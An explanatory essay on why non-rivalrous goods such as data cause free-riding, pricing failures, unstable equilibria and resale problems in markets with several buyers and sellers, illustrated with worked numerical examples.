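# Why non-rivalrous goods such as data lead to free-riding and inefficiency in markets with several buyers and sellers

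## What makes data non-rivalrous, and is it a public good?

A good is non-rivalrous when one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. Data fits this description well, since a bank, a retailer and a university can all use the same complete table of purchase records at the same time. Economists developed the theory of such goods with lighthouses, national defence and radio broadcasts in mind, long before firms traded data as a product. The theory also applies to data markets, where several buyers often deal with several sellers, and the main problem it describes, free-riding, occurs there too. Free-riding means benefiting from a good that others pay for or produce while contributing less than one's benefit would justify. If one buyer pays for better data and a second buyer gets to use it, the second has little reason to pay. Free-riding usually leaves a market with too little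 of the good, though data also has features that can push a market towards too much.

### Rivalry and excludability

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) contrast data with a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time. When one person uses the rice or the hour, less is left for others, but any number of firms can train software on the same million labelled images without using them up.

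Whether a firm can access the images is a separate question of excludability. A good is excludable when its holder can stop people who do not pay from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), a founding paper of modern growth theory, treats rivalry as purely technological and excludability as dependent on both technology and law. For example, the code of a computer program is non-rivalrous in every country, but whether it is excludable depends on copyright and encryption.

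Crossing the two properties gives four types of good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out in a grid much like this one (the data examples are additions):

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: food, clothes | Club goods: a film in a cinema, an encrypted dataset |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resources: fish stocks | Public goods: national defence, a dataset that anyone can download |

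Goods move between the cells. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not paid.

Most data is a club good, meaning that it is non-rivalrous but excludable. Purtova and van Maanen (2022) reviewed the economic literature in *Thinking of data as an economic good* and found near-complete agreement that data has both properties. Economists disagree more about information in general, since it is hard to stop an idea from spreading once people know it. Data, by contrast, is stored on hardware, and whoever controls the hardware controls access to the data.

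Data is non-rivalrous by nature, but it stays excludable only if someone restricts access to it. Carmakers keep their driving data secret. Some sellers write contracts that forbid buyers to resell, and others rely on encryption or on laws against scraping websites. Without such barriers, the same data becomes a public good.

Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods…*, point out that economists sometimes use "public good" for any non-rivalrous good, and they use it that way themselves. In the stricter sense, which is now standard, a public good must also be non-excludable. Most commercial data is excludable, so it does not qualify.

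### The first copy and the next one

A non-rivalrous good can be expensive to produce, but it only has to be produced once. Romer's example is the design of a hard disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. By contrast, training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, because the skill is tied to the person who learned it.

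Like the design, data costs money to produce but almost nothing to copy. Someone has to run the survey, label the images or maintain the sensors, and more careful work costs more. Romer concedes that free copying is an idealisation but says the argument does not depend on its being literally true. For data, the idealisation is more accurate for copying than for sharing. Purtova and van Maanen observe that a hospital that opens its records to outsiders has to pay for infrastructure, staff and legal compliance.

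Data therefore has two distinct marginal costs. The marginal cost of another copy is close to zero, but more data, or more accurate data, has a significant marginal cost that somebody has to pay.

### When copies lose value

Suppose a trader has a forecast that a share price is about to rise. The trader can send it to a thousand others and still have it, so the forecast is non-rivalrous in use. But its value is rivalrous, because if all of them buy at once, the price jumps before most of them have traded, leaving little profit to share.

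Financial data is the standard case. According to *Valuing Financial Data*, one thing that makes data valuable to an investor is that it covers assets about which others are uninformed. *Open data and financial market quality* studies an extreme case, data on how much trading happens for reasons unrelated to an asset's worth. Such data contains no information about what the asset is worth and is useful only for outmanoeuvring other traders.

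The effect also applies outside finance. In the model in Liu, Ma and Veldkamp's *Data sales and data dilution* (2025), two randomly paired producers make each product, and data lowers a producer's costs. If both have the data, or neither does, their costs are equal and price competition wipes out their profit. A producer gains from the data only when its competitor lacks it. If that gain is 100, the expected value of holding the data is 100 times the share of producers without it, which is 75 when a quarter of producers have it, 50 when half do, and zero when all do. In the working-paper version, this value is x(a − bn), where x is the quality of the data, n is the number of holders, a is a constant, and b is how strongly each additional holder erodes the value. Liu and colleagues call the all-or-nothing profit extreme and use it as a simple stand-in for a wider pattern.

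Some writers dispute that data is non-rivalrous. Priscilla Regan argued in 2002 that personal information loses value to one user when another uses it, and that its quality degrades as people come to distrust the market and withdraw. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz made a similar case in 2021, counting harm to individuals and society as a kind of depletion. Both arguments class data with resources that can be depleted, such as fish stocks. Renda (2023), in *Data Policy*, holds that data can be rival or non-rival depending on context.

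Purtova and van Maanen reply that privacy or trust deteriorates in these accounts, while the data itself is as good as before. The same reply works for the trading signal. The forecast is intact after a thousand people have read it, but their trades have used up the gap between today's price and tomorrow's. The effect can also change sign. Liu and colleagues note that in a speculative attack, where traders profit by acting together, data may gain value as others acquire it, and *A Survey on Data Markets (2024)* allows for the same among collaborators. Because the effect depends on how the users are related, it is hard to describe as a property of the good.

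The reply therefore seems right about the definition. The objection still matters in practice, because what a buyer will pay depends on who else has the data, and free copying makes the losses to competing buyers worse, as Hossain and Chen (2023) point out in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity makes a different criticism, arguing that Jones and Tonetti overrate how useful one firm's data is to another. Two researchers asked engineers and executives what they could build from exported Facebook data, and were told that it was too tailored to Facebook to be much use for anything else. Assessors valued the loyalty programme of the casino company Caesars at nearly $1 billion, but another company would have struggled to absorb it. These are only two cases, and they concern how much a second user gains from data. Neither shows that the second user's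 use leaves less for the first. If the second user gains nothing, however, there is no benefit to free-ride on.

### How much of a shared good is enough

Economists judge market outcomes against the social optimum, the outcome with the largest total benefit net of total cost, regardless of who pays. Markets miss this optimum when decisions have externalities, which are gains or losses to others that prices don't pass back to the person deciding. Factory smoke is the usual example of a loss. A buyer who pays for more accurate data creates a gain for others who then use it.

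Paul Samuelson gave the modern condition for the right amount of a shared good in a 1954 article, which was two and a half pages long according to Pickhardt's (2006) *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. Samuelson later described the article as a mathematical statement of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. It dealt with what he called collective consumption goods, which people enjoy in common without reducing one another's consumption. Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability in 1959.

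For a private good, the efficient amount is the one at which each user's own marginal benefit (the benefit of one more unit) equals the marginal cost. A loaf feeds one household, so only that household's benefit counts. One more unit of a non-rivalrous good serves everyone at once, so the benefits add up:

marginal benefit to user 1 + marginal benefit to user 2 + … = marginal cost

The marginal cost in this condition is the cost of producing more or better data, not the cost of copying it. Suppose an extra hour of checking a dataset costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two firms. Neither firm would pay for the hour alone, but it is worth $120 to them together, so the checking is worth doing.

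The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates free-riding with a radio station that costs 150. Bob and Sally each value it at 100, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays, Bob gains 100 by not contributing and 25 by contributing. If Sally does not pay, Bob gains nothing by not contributing and loses 50 by paying alone. Bob is better off not contributing in either case, and so is Sally, so the station is not built. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the outcome in which they split the cost.

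### Two buyers and one dataset

The all-or-nothing example of the radio station is a little crude, because buyers of data can usually choose how much quality to pay for. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses the general case, in which each party decides how much to contribute and everyone enjoys the total.

Suppose two buyers rely on the same dataset. Each loses 8/(1 + e) from inaccuracy, where e is the total effort put into the data, so each loses 8 if there is no effort. Each unit of effort costs 1.

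Start with the social optimum. The two losses and the cost of effort add up to

16/(1 + e) + e.

More effort reduces each buyer's loss at the rate 8/(1 + e)² and their combined loss at the rate 16/(1 + e)². By Samuelson's condition, effort should increase until this combined rate equals the cost of 1 per unit of effort. This gives (1 + e)² = 16, so e = 3. Each buyer then loses 8/4 = 2, and the total cost is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

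Now let each buyer decide alone. Buyer 1 pays for an amount x₁, takes buyer 2's amount x₂ as given, and minimises

8/(1 + x₁ + x₂) + x₁.

Buyer 1 counts only its own benefit, so it stops when 8/(1 + e)² = 1, which gives 1 + e = √8 ≈ 2.83, or e ≈ 1.83. The same condition applies to Buyer 2, so it stops at the same total. Each buyer now loses 8/2.83 ≈ 2.83, and the total cost is 2.83 + 2.83 + 1.83 ≈ 7.49. Economists call the ratio of this cost to the optimal cost of 7 the price of anarchy. Here it is about 1.07, and a value of 1 would mean no waste.

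Both buyers would be better off if they agreed on 3 units and paid for 1.5 each, but the agreement would break down without something to enforce it. Each buyer would bear a cost of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 under the agreement, compared with 3.74 when they split 1.83 units evenly. But if buyer 2 keeps to the deal, buyer 1 can reduce its own cost to about 3.16 by cutting its purchase to 0.33 units. Total effort then falls back to 1.83, and buyer 2's cost rises to about 4.33.

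The calculation determines total effort but not who pays for it. An even split is an equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which buyer 1 pays for everything and bears 4.66 while buyer 2 pays nothing and bears 2.83. Bergstrom and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under weak assumptions, but they assume that a richer party wants more of the shared good. These two buyers want the same accuracy whatever their wealth, so the division of the bill is undetermined. Wadhwa and Dong find a similar ambiguity when buyers offer contracts that reward data quality.

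If an outside foundation pays for 1 unit of effort, the buyers cut their own purchases from 1.83 units to 0.83, and the data is no better than before. Accuracy improves only if the foundation funds more than 1.83 units, at which point the buyers pay nothing.

The 7% waste grows with the number of buyers. With eight buyers, the optimum is 7 units of effort at a total cost of 15. Each buyer still stops where its own benefit equals the cost, so effort stays at 1.83 and the total cost is about 24.5, about 63% above the optimum.

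Even with free-riding, sharing data is better than not sharing it. If data were rivalrous, each of the two original buyers would need its own 1.83 units, and the total cost would be about 9.31 instead of 7.49.

The shortfall in effort depends on the assumptions that each buyer benefits from what the other pays for and that neither is harmed by the other's accuracy. If the buyers were competitors, the second assumption could fail, and they might buy too much. The first assumption is weaker if the seller can refuse the data to non-payers, because a buyer who pays nothing then gets nothing. Exclusion does less to prevent free-riding when both buyers pay the same data source, because the extra care one pays for also improves the other's copy.

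## Why can no single price both pay for data and let everyone use it?

A seller who can refuse data to non-payers still has to decide what to charge. Once a dataset exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so everyone who would gain from it should have it. That requires a price near zero, which brings in almost no money to pay for collecting the data.

### One dataset, three buyers

Suppose a table of purchase records is worth 9 to a bank, 6 to a retailer and 3 to a university. They don't compete, so the table is worth the same to each of them no matter who else has it, and together they value it at 18. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, only 9, 6 and 3 are worth considering, because any price in between gives up revenue without gaining a customer.

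| Price | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bank | 9 |
| 6 | Bank and retailer | 12 |
| 3 | All three | 9 |

The best price for the seller is 6, which raises 12 and shuts out the university.

If the table costs 10 to produce, the seller produces it and earns a profit of 2. The university gets no copy, even though supplying one would cost nothing, so the total benefit net of cost is 5 instead of 8. The university would buy at a price of 3, but the revenue of 9 would not cover the cost. If the table costs 13, no single price brings in enough revenue to cover the cost, so the seller does not produce it, although it is worth 5 more than it costs.

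If the table costs 9 or less, a price of 3 would cover the cost and serve all three buyers, but the seller would still charge 6 because that brings in 12 instead of 9. If the table costs more than 9, even a seller who only wanted to break even could not serve all three at a single price.

Marginal-cost pricing means charging each buyer only what one more unit costs. For data, this means giving copies away and funding production some other way. Harold Hotelling argued in 1938 that railways and bridges should charge marginal cost and that taxes should cover the rest. Ronald Coase objected in 1946 that nobody would then find out whether users valued the service at more than its full cost. Likewise, a government that gives away the purchase records serves all three users, but it gets no evidence from sales on whether the records are worth 18 or 8, so it cannot easily tell whether spending 13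 was sensible.

Rules that open a firm's data to others can reduce how much data is produced. *Data Neutrality, Data Supply, and Market Competition* (Fang and Kim, 2026) finds that strong access rules for platform data intensify competition among the firms that use it, but weaken the platform's incentive to collect and refine it. The resulting loss of data can outweigh the gain from competition.

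Liu and colleagues find that higher prices can benefit consumers. A data monopolist may have little pricing power because it cannot promise today's customers that it won't sell to more people tomorrow. Subscriptions restore that power, and consumers are better off because the monopolist keeps its incentive to invest in quality.

### A separate price for each buyer

The problem in the example comes from charging everyone the same price. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each user of a shared good should pay a price equal to that user's own marginal benefit. By Samuelson's condition, these prices add up to the cost of the last unit when the best amount of the good is provided.

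Suppose inaccurate data costs the bank 12/(1 + e) and the retailer 4/(1 + e), where e is the effort put into accuracy and each unit of effort costs 1. The combined loss is 16/(1 + e), so the best amount of effort is 3, as in the earlier example with two equal buyers. At that point one more unit is worth 12/16 = 0.75 to the bank and 4/16 = 0.25 to the retailer. If each pays that amount per unit, the bank asks for effort until 12/(1 + e)² = 0.75, and the retailer until 4/(1 + e)² = 0.25. Both therefore choose e = 3, and their payments of 2.25 and 0.75 cover the cost of 3.

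The table of purchase records can only be supplied whole, so it has no last unit to price. Any set of charges works if it adds up to the cost and no buyer pays more than the data is worth to them. A natural choice is to split the cost in proportion to each buyer's value. At a cost of 10, the bank pays 5, the retailer 3.33 and the university 1.67. At a cost of 13, they pay 6.50, 4.33 and 2.17. In both cases the seller breaks even and everyone gets the data.

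The seller has to know the buyers' values, but buyers gain by understating them. Suppose the table costs 10 to produce and the seller asks each buyer for its value. If the bank answers 1 instead of 9, the reported values still add up to 10, so the seller produces the table and the bank pays 1 instead of 5. If the retailer answers 0.1 while the others are honest, it pays about 0.08 instead of 3.33. But if the bank and the retailer both do this, the reported total is only 4.1, and the seller abandons a table worth 18. Excluding non-payers doesn't prevent this, because both buyers are willing to pay something and the seller cannot tell how much more they would pay. Some payment rules do make it best for buyers to report their values honestly, but those rules have their own drawbacks.

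Price discrimination means charging different customers different prices for the same thing. A seller who knew all three values could charge 9, 6 and 3, collect 18 and serve everyone. This reaches the social optimum, although the buyers keep none of the gain. The seller doesn't need to know each buyer's value, however. In practice, sellers use signs of value that they can observe, such as whether the buyer is a company or a university. Charging companies 6 and universities 3 raises 15, which covers a cost of 13 and still serves everyone. The scheme fails if the university can pass its copy on to the bank.

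With versioning, the seller offers a worse product at a lower price and hopes that only buyers who place a low value on the data will choose it. Suppose a year-old version of the table is worth 3 to each buyer, because the university studies history while the companies mostly need current data. The seller can charge 6 for the current version and 3 for the old one, and again collects 15. If the retailer valued the old version at 4, it would buy that version instead unless the seller cut the price of the current one to 5, which would reduce revenue to 13.

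The method also requires a defect that bothers the high-value buyers more. A random half of the records would not work, because it would be worth half as much to everyone. To sell it to the university for 1.50, the seller would have to cut the full price from 6 to 4.50 to keep the retailer from switching, and total revenue would be 10.50 instead of 12. Buyers can also sometimes undo the defect. If the seller adds fresh random noise to each cheap copy, a buyer can buy several copies and average the noise away.

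### Why supply and demand do not set the price

Economists usually explain the prices of ordinary goods by competitive equilibrium, in which each buyer purchases what it likes best at the going prices and purchases add up to the available supply. *How to Price Data* (Kulkarni, Shahkar and Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land and two buyers with budgets of $1 and $2. The price settles at $3, and the buyers get a third and two thirds of the plot. If the good is a dataset instead, a price of $3 leads to the same division. A price of $2 also brings in $3 in total, but the richer buyer gets the whole dataset and the poorer one gets half. Supply doesn't rule out either price, because the seller can provide the whole dataset to both buyers.

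Chaudhury (2025), in *Towards Equilibrium Theory in Data Markets*, presents a way to adapt the concept. The idea behind competitive equilibrium is that buyers consume everything that sellers produce. For land, this means that the buyers' shares add up to the whole plot. For data, it is enough that one buyer takes the whole dataset, since others can use the same records. Total demand for a dataset is therefore the largest amount that any one buyer wants:

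demand for a rivalrous good = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

demand for a dataset = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With this definition, market-clearing prices exist and are unique in Chaudhury's model, but they can earn the seller far less than other prices would. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with one dataset and n buyers. One buyer has a budget of 2, the others have 1.9 each, and each values the dataset at exactly its budget. At any price below 2, the richest buyer can afford more than one whole dataset and would ask for it, so demand exceeds supply. The market clears only at 2 or above, where nobody else buys and revenue is at most 2. At a price of 1.9, everyone buys and revenue is 1.9n, which is 190 with 100 buyers. (The paper gives 1.9(n − 1), which leaves out the richest buyer.)

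It is also bad for the buyers, because it shuts out 99 of them to avoid a shortage, even though data cannot run out. In this example, the price that earns the most also lets everyone buy, because the buyers' values are almost equal. Revenue and use conflict in the 9-6-3 example because the buyers' values are far apart.

*Data Sharing Markets* (2021) reaches a more favourable result by assuming instead that sharing data is costly to the party that shares it, and that the cost of sharing with several others is the sum of the separate costs. Competitive prices then exist, and they can support the social optimum if each buyer pays exactly what it costs to share with that buyer. But this requires a different price for each buyer, and each price covers only the marginal cost of sharing the data and none of the cost of producing it.

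For rivalrous goods, market-clearing prices also maximise revenue when buyers weigh value against money, but a seller of data has to search for the revenue-maximising prices directly. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the seller only needs to consider prices equal to some buyer's value, just as only 9, 6 and 3 mattered above. With three buyers, that means three possible prices for one dataset, but 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible price lists for 20 datasets. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the maximum revenue, unless P = NP, but they give an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 63% of it.

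### When several sellers compete

Competition may not stop sellers from charging too much. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied a few sellers competing for the same buyers and found that prices may never settle.

In the model, each buyer wants to estimate an unknown number, such as next month's demand for a product. A data record is a noisy measurement of that number. The buyer values data by how much it increases the precision of its estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance. If the number and the noise follow independent normal distributions, each record adds a fixed amount of precision, so the value of a purchase is a weighted sum of the quantities bought. Buyers have fixed budgets, can buy fractions of a dataset, and get no benefit from unspent money. They buy the data with the most value per dollar first and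 continue until they run out of money or data. Each seller sets one price and tries to maximise revenue.

With rivalrous goods, market-clearing prices are a Nash equilibrium of this kind of game. At those prices a seller has sold out, so cutting the price brings no extra sales, and raising it does not make buyers spend more on the good. A data seller never runs out of copies, so cutting the price can bring extra sales as long as some buyers do not yet have the whole dataset.

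Chaudhury's talk includes an example with two datasets and 101 buyers. A hundred small buyers have $3 each and value dataset 1 five times as highly as dataset 2. One rich buyer has $10 and wants only dataset 1. So the small buyers buy dataset 1 first whenever it costs less than five times as much as dataset 2.

| Price of dataset 1 | Price of dataset 2 | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
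| $10 | $2 | $110 | $200 |
| $9 | $2 | $309 | $0 |
| $9 | just under $1.80 | about $129 | about $180 |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | $252.50 | $50 |

When dataset 1 costs $10 and dataset 2 costs $2, the small buyers are indifferent about the order, and in the example they buy dataset 2 first. Each spends $2 on it and the remaining $1 on a tenth of dataset 1. Seller 1 then cuts its price to $9, and the small buyers spend all their money on dataset 1. Seller 2 cuts its price to just under $1.80, and they go back to buying dataset 2 first. Further rounds of undercutting can lower the prices to $2.50 and $0.50.

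At those prices, every small buyer can afford both datasets in full, and the rich buyer gets all it wants. But the prices do not last, because the rich buyer is paying $2.50 when it has $10 to spend. If seller 1 goes back to $10, each small buyer still has $2.50 left after buying dataset 2 and spends it on a quarter of dataset 1. Seller 1 loses nothing from the small buyers, gains $7.50 from the rich one, and earns $260. Seller 2 can then raise its price to almost $2, and the undercutting starts again.

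Chaudhury and colleagues use approximate equilibria to measure how unstable such a market can be. Prices form a c-approximate equilibrium if no seller can multiply its revenue by more than c by changing its own price, so c = 1 is an exact Nash equilibrium. In their example, each of n − 1 poor buyers has a budget of 1 and values dataset 1 0.733(n − 1) times as much as dataset 2. The rich buyer has a budget of 0.860(n − 1) and again wants only dataset 1. When n is large, no 1.363-approximate equilibrium exists, so whatever the two prices are, at least one seller can increase its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price.

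Differences in either taste or wealth can be enough to leave a data market without an equilibrium. *RARE* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) considers a market with two sellers and at least two buyers, who have equal budgets and value each dataset somewhere between 1 and 2. An equilibrium exists only if all the buyers value the two datasets in the same ratio, which has probability zero if their values are drawn at random from a continuous range. Kulkarni and colleagues construct a market with no equilibrium in which 101 buyers have identical values, but one has a budget of 10 and the rest have 1.

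### Can richer prices or cautious sellers restore stability?

One possible remedy is to let the price per record rise with the quantity bought. A seller with a million rows might charge $5 per million for the first 400,000 and $8 per million for the rest, so that the full table costs $6.80. This piecewise-linear, convex schedule lets the seller offer a cheap portion to poor buyers and still collect more from rich ones, much as versioning does.

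Chaudhury and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium may still not exist, but they guarantee a set of schedules at which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a single uniform price. Their proof starts with sellers who choose uniform prices at random, for whom a stable outcome does exist, and then replaces each seller's random choice with a schedule. A seller who would have charged $5 with probability 0.4 and $8 with probability 0.6 instead sells 40% of the data at the $5 rate and 60% at the $8 rate. The factor of two arises because this schedule earns at least half as much as the random prices would have on average.

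The theorem is weaker than the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign suggested when it announced, in *When data doesn't play by the rules* (2026), that under the richer pricing "a stable equilibrium is guaranteed to exist". A seller might still gain 100% by switching to a uniform price, and the guarantee does not cover switches to another schedule. The researchers defend testing only switches to a uniform price by arguing that finding the best schedule is computationally hard, so real sellers may only consider simple changes. This is plausible for a small data vendor, but perhaps less so for a large one with a pricing team.

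The simulations were more encouraging. The researchers divided a set of news headlines among 5 to 25 sellers and had 5 to 20 buyers use them to predict stock price movements. In each round, sellers moved their price schedules a tenth of the way towards a calculated response to the other sellers. Prices settled within 137 rounds in every case, and no seller could then gain by switching to a uniform price. The schedules were nearly uniform, with two price steps or fewer on average.

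However, every simulated buyer had the same budget, so the experiment left out the gap between rich and poor buyers that the counterexample depends on. The headlines were also split at random, which probably made the datasets close substitutes that buyers valued in similar ratios. According to the theorem in *RARE*, a two-seller market needs equal budgets and equal ratios to have an equilibrium. The simulations may have settled because they resembled this exceptional case.

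*RARE* offers another remedy, which is to change what sellers expect. In a Nash equilibrium, each seller assumes that the others will keep their prices fixed if it changes its own. Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 1. Buyer 1 values seller 1's dataset at 1.5 and seller 2's at 1, and buyer 2 values them at 1 and 1.5. At prices of 0.50 each, both buyers buy both datasets and each seller earns 1. If seller 1 raises its price to 0.74, it earns 1.24 and seller 2 earns 0.76. But seller 2 can match the new price, and then each earns 1 again. If seller 1 expects this, it has no reason to raise its price.

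Chaudhury and colleagues call prices stable if, after any change by one seller, the other sellers can respond in a way that removes that seller's gain without reducing their own revenue. They prove that, under some technical conditions, such prices exist when buyers have equal budgets. When budgets are unequal, they prove only that a seller's gain is limited to a factor of the average budget divided by the smallest.

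This kind of stability does not ensure that people get to use the data. In the example, any equal pair of prices of 0.50 or more is stable. At 0.50 each buyer gets both datasets, and at 10 each gets a tenth of one, but the sellers earn the same. Chaudhury and colleagues describe a process that avoids the bad outcomes. If prices start at zero and sellers raise them only as far as they could defend against the others' responses, buyers with equal budgets can afford everything throughout.

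Kulkarni and colleagues return to separate prices for each buyer. Suppose a buyer has a budget of $10 and values two datasets equally. If each seller charges that buyer $5, the buyer gets both datasets and neither seller can gain by changing its price. A buyer with $1 likewise pays $0.50 for each dataset. The sellers earn every dollar the buyers have, and every buyer gets both datasets, but the sellers need to know each buyer's budget and prevent resale.

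### Datasets that are useful only together

The datasets so far have been substitutes, whose sellers compete for the same money. Other datasets are complements, which are worth more together than apart. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a company testing a vaccine needs patient records from hospitals in every region to represent the whole population. When sellers of complements set their prices separately, buyers pay more than they would to a single joint seller.

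Augustin Cournot (1838, reprinted 2008) proved this with copper and zinc, which he imagined as having no use except to make brass. The same calculation works for two datasets. Suppose that at a combined price of p, 12 − p buyers want the pair. A joint seller maximises p(12 − p), charges 6, sells to 6 buyers and earns 36. If two sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 maximises

p₁(12 − p₁ − p₂),

which gives p₁ = (12 − p₂)/2. By symmetry both charge 4. The pair now costs 8, only 4 buyers take it, and the sellers earn 16 each, or 32 together. Separate ownership makes both the buyers and the sellers worse off.

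The reason is an externality between the sellers. When one seller cuts its price, more people buy the pair and the other seller earns more, but the seller who made the cut does not take that gain into account. The problem gets worse with more sellers. With five, each charges 2, the set costs 10, only 2 buyers remain, and the sellers earn 20 between them. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, notes that European merger guidelines recognise the "Cournot effect" as a reason a merger between sellers of complements may lower prices. Mergers between sellers of substitutes tend to raise prices instead.

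Joint ownership removes the extra markup but not the conflict between revenue and use. A joint seller would still charge 6, which excludes half of the 12 buyers who would take the pair for free.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for complementary datasets when buyers need them in fixed proportions and each buyer requires some minimum amount. But there can be several equilibria, and sellers who set prices separately often end up at a poor one. In 1,000 simulated markets with 100 buyers and 100 sellers, price adjustments starting from zero gave buyers an average of 77% of the benefit available at the best equilibrium, and only 7% in the worst market. The researchers suggest that a platform calculate the best equilibrium and recommend its prices to sellers, since no seller could gain by changing its price alone.

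## What happens when buyers can copy and resell the data?

Charging each buyer a separate price only works if buyers can't pass their copies on. If they can, every sale may create a new competitor for the seller. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly.

### Inspecting before paying

Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they have the information and no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. Suppose an inventor has an idea that is worth 100 to a large firm, but could earn only 30 by developing it alone. In the model in *NDAI Agreements* (2025), the firm can use whatever the inventor discloses without paying for it, so the inventor discloses nothing and a gain of 70 is lost.

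A dataset is easier to sell than an idea because the seller can show part of it. Liu and colleagues note that data vendors often offer a free sample. A thousand rows out of a million can reveal a lot about the data's accuracy while giving away little of its value.

Arrow suggested that buyers who can't inspect information may rely on the average value of similar information in the past. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how this can drive good data out of the market. Suppose half of all datasets are worth 10 and half are worth 2, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most 6, so sellers who need more than 6 to cover the cost of a good dataset leave the market. If all the good datasets disappear, the price falls to 2.

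### Each buyer becomes a seller

In *Reselling Information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2022) set aside the inspection problem and study resale. In their main example, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. Any two of the three can trade when they meet, and meetings happen at random times. They bargain to a price that evenly splits what they gain by trading now instead of waiting. If resale is impossible, each buyer pays 1/2 and the seller earns 1 in total.

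Now suppose resale is possible and buyer 1 already has the information. Buyer 2 can get it from either of the others. A seller who lets buyer 2 walk away has about an even chance of losing the sale to its competitor, so selling now gains it about half the price. Buyer 2 gains only a little time by buying now. An even split requires these two gains to be equal, so the price has to be very low. The formula in the paper simplifies to

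price = 1/(2 + λ/r),

where λ is how often each pair meets and r is the rate at which the parties discount the future. If each pair meets once a month on average and the discount rate is 5% a year, λ/r is 240 and the price is about 0.004. Even with one meeting a year, it is only about 0.045.

The low resale price also affects the first sale. If the seller will sell to whichever buyer it meets, each buyer would rather free-ride by waiting for the other to buy first. Neither will pay much, so the seller earns almost nothing.

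The seller can do better by refusing to deal with buyer 2 until buyer 1 has bought. Buyer 1 then has nothing to gain by waiting and pays 1/2. The refusal is credible because the seller and buyer 2 both prefer it. If they wait, buyer 2 can expect to get the information almost for free, a gain of about 1, and the seller can expect 1/2 from buyer 1. Their combined gain is then about 1.5, compared with about 1 if they trade immediately.

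Ali and colleagues prove that the seller cannot earn more than this if everyone's behaviour depends only on who currently has the information. With ten buyers, the seller earns 1/2 instead of the 5 it would earn without resale. All ten buyers get the information once it exists, but if it costs 2 to produce, nobody will produce it, even though it is worth 10.

The model assumes that buyers don't mind others having the information. A trader with a valuable forecast would mind, and might keep it private instead of reselling it. Resale is therefore a bigger threat to data such as maps or weather records, whose users mostly don't compete with one another.

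### Collecting payment in advance

The seller can recover the lost revenue by collecting money before it releases any information. In the two-buyer example, it lets one buyer pay 1/2 in advance without receiving the information yet. The other buyer must then make the first purchase, at a price of 1/2. After that purchase, two sellers compete, so the buyer who prepaid gets the information for almost nothing. The seller earns 1 in total, as much as it would if resale were impossible. With ten buyers, nine prepay, the tenth buys the information, and the seller earns 5.

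Buyers are willing to prepay because there is always one fewer place than buyers. Whoever misses out has to pay 1/2 for the information itself, so a place is worth about 1/2. The seller has no reason to release the information early, since it would lose the remaining prepayments.

This equilibrium depends on resale, so the seller doesn't need a contract against it. Buyers prepay only if they expect a cheap copy later, and they must also know how many others have prepaid and that the number of places is limited. Ali and colleagues suggest recording the payments on a public blockchain. They assume that everyone values the information equally, but expect the result to hold more generally.

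Another difficulty is that buyers must pay before they see the information. The model assumes that they know its value, but Arrow's paradox calls that assumption into question. Prepayment seems more realistic for a few firms dealing with a reputable supplier than for strangers on an open marketplace.

Another approach is to give earlier sellers a share of later sales. *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (2026) describes an existing proposal that traces resales on a blockchain and pays earlier sellers a fixed fraction of the revenue. In simulations in *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (2026), sharing profits along the resale chain increased the number of trades by 120% and total welfare by 50.4%. However, a platform can only share revenue from sales it can observe, and resellers who want to keep all the money can trade elsewhere.

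### The seller as its own competitor

Even if no buyer resells, the original seller can undercut itself by selling more copies later. Ronald Coase described a similar problem for durable goods in 1972. Customers who expect a monopolist to cut its price later won't pay a high price now. The problem can be worse for data, because later sales may also reduce the value of the copies that earlier customers own.

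Liu and colleagues analyse this case. As in the earlier example from their model, suppose the data is worth 100 a year times the share of producers who don't have it. There are 90 producers, and everyone values a dollar next year at 75 cents today. If the seller could promise never to sell more than 45 copies, each copy would be worth 50 a year, or 200 in present value, and the seller would earn 9,000.

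But once 45 producers have paid, the seller can make more money by selling to the others. Buyers expect this, so the promise is worthless. The model's formulas give the following path instead:

| Year | New buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 133 |
| 2 | 20 | 89 |
| 3 | 13 | 59 |

Sales continue this way until almost everyone has the data, and the seller's total revenue is worth 6,000 today. The first 30 buyers would have paid 267 each if they had been sure nobody else would get a copy. The seller loses more when people care more about the future. If a dollar next year is worth 96 cents today, the seller earns only a third of what it could earn with a binding promise.

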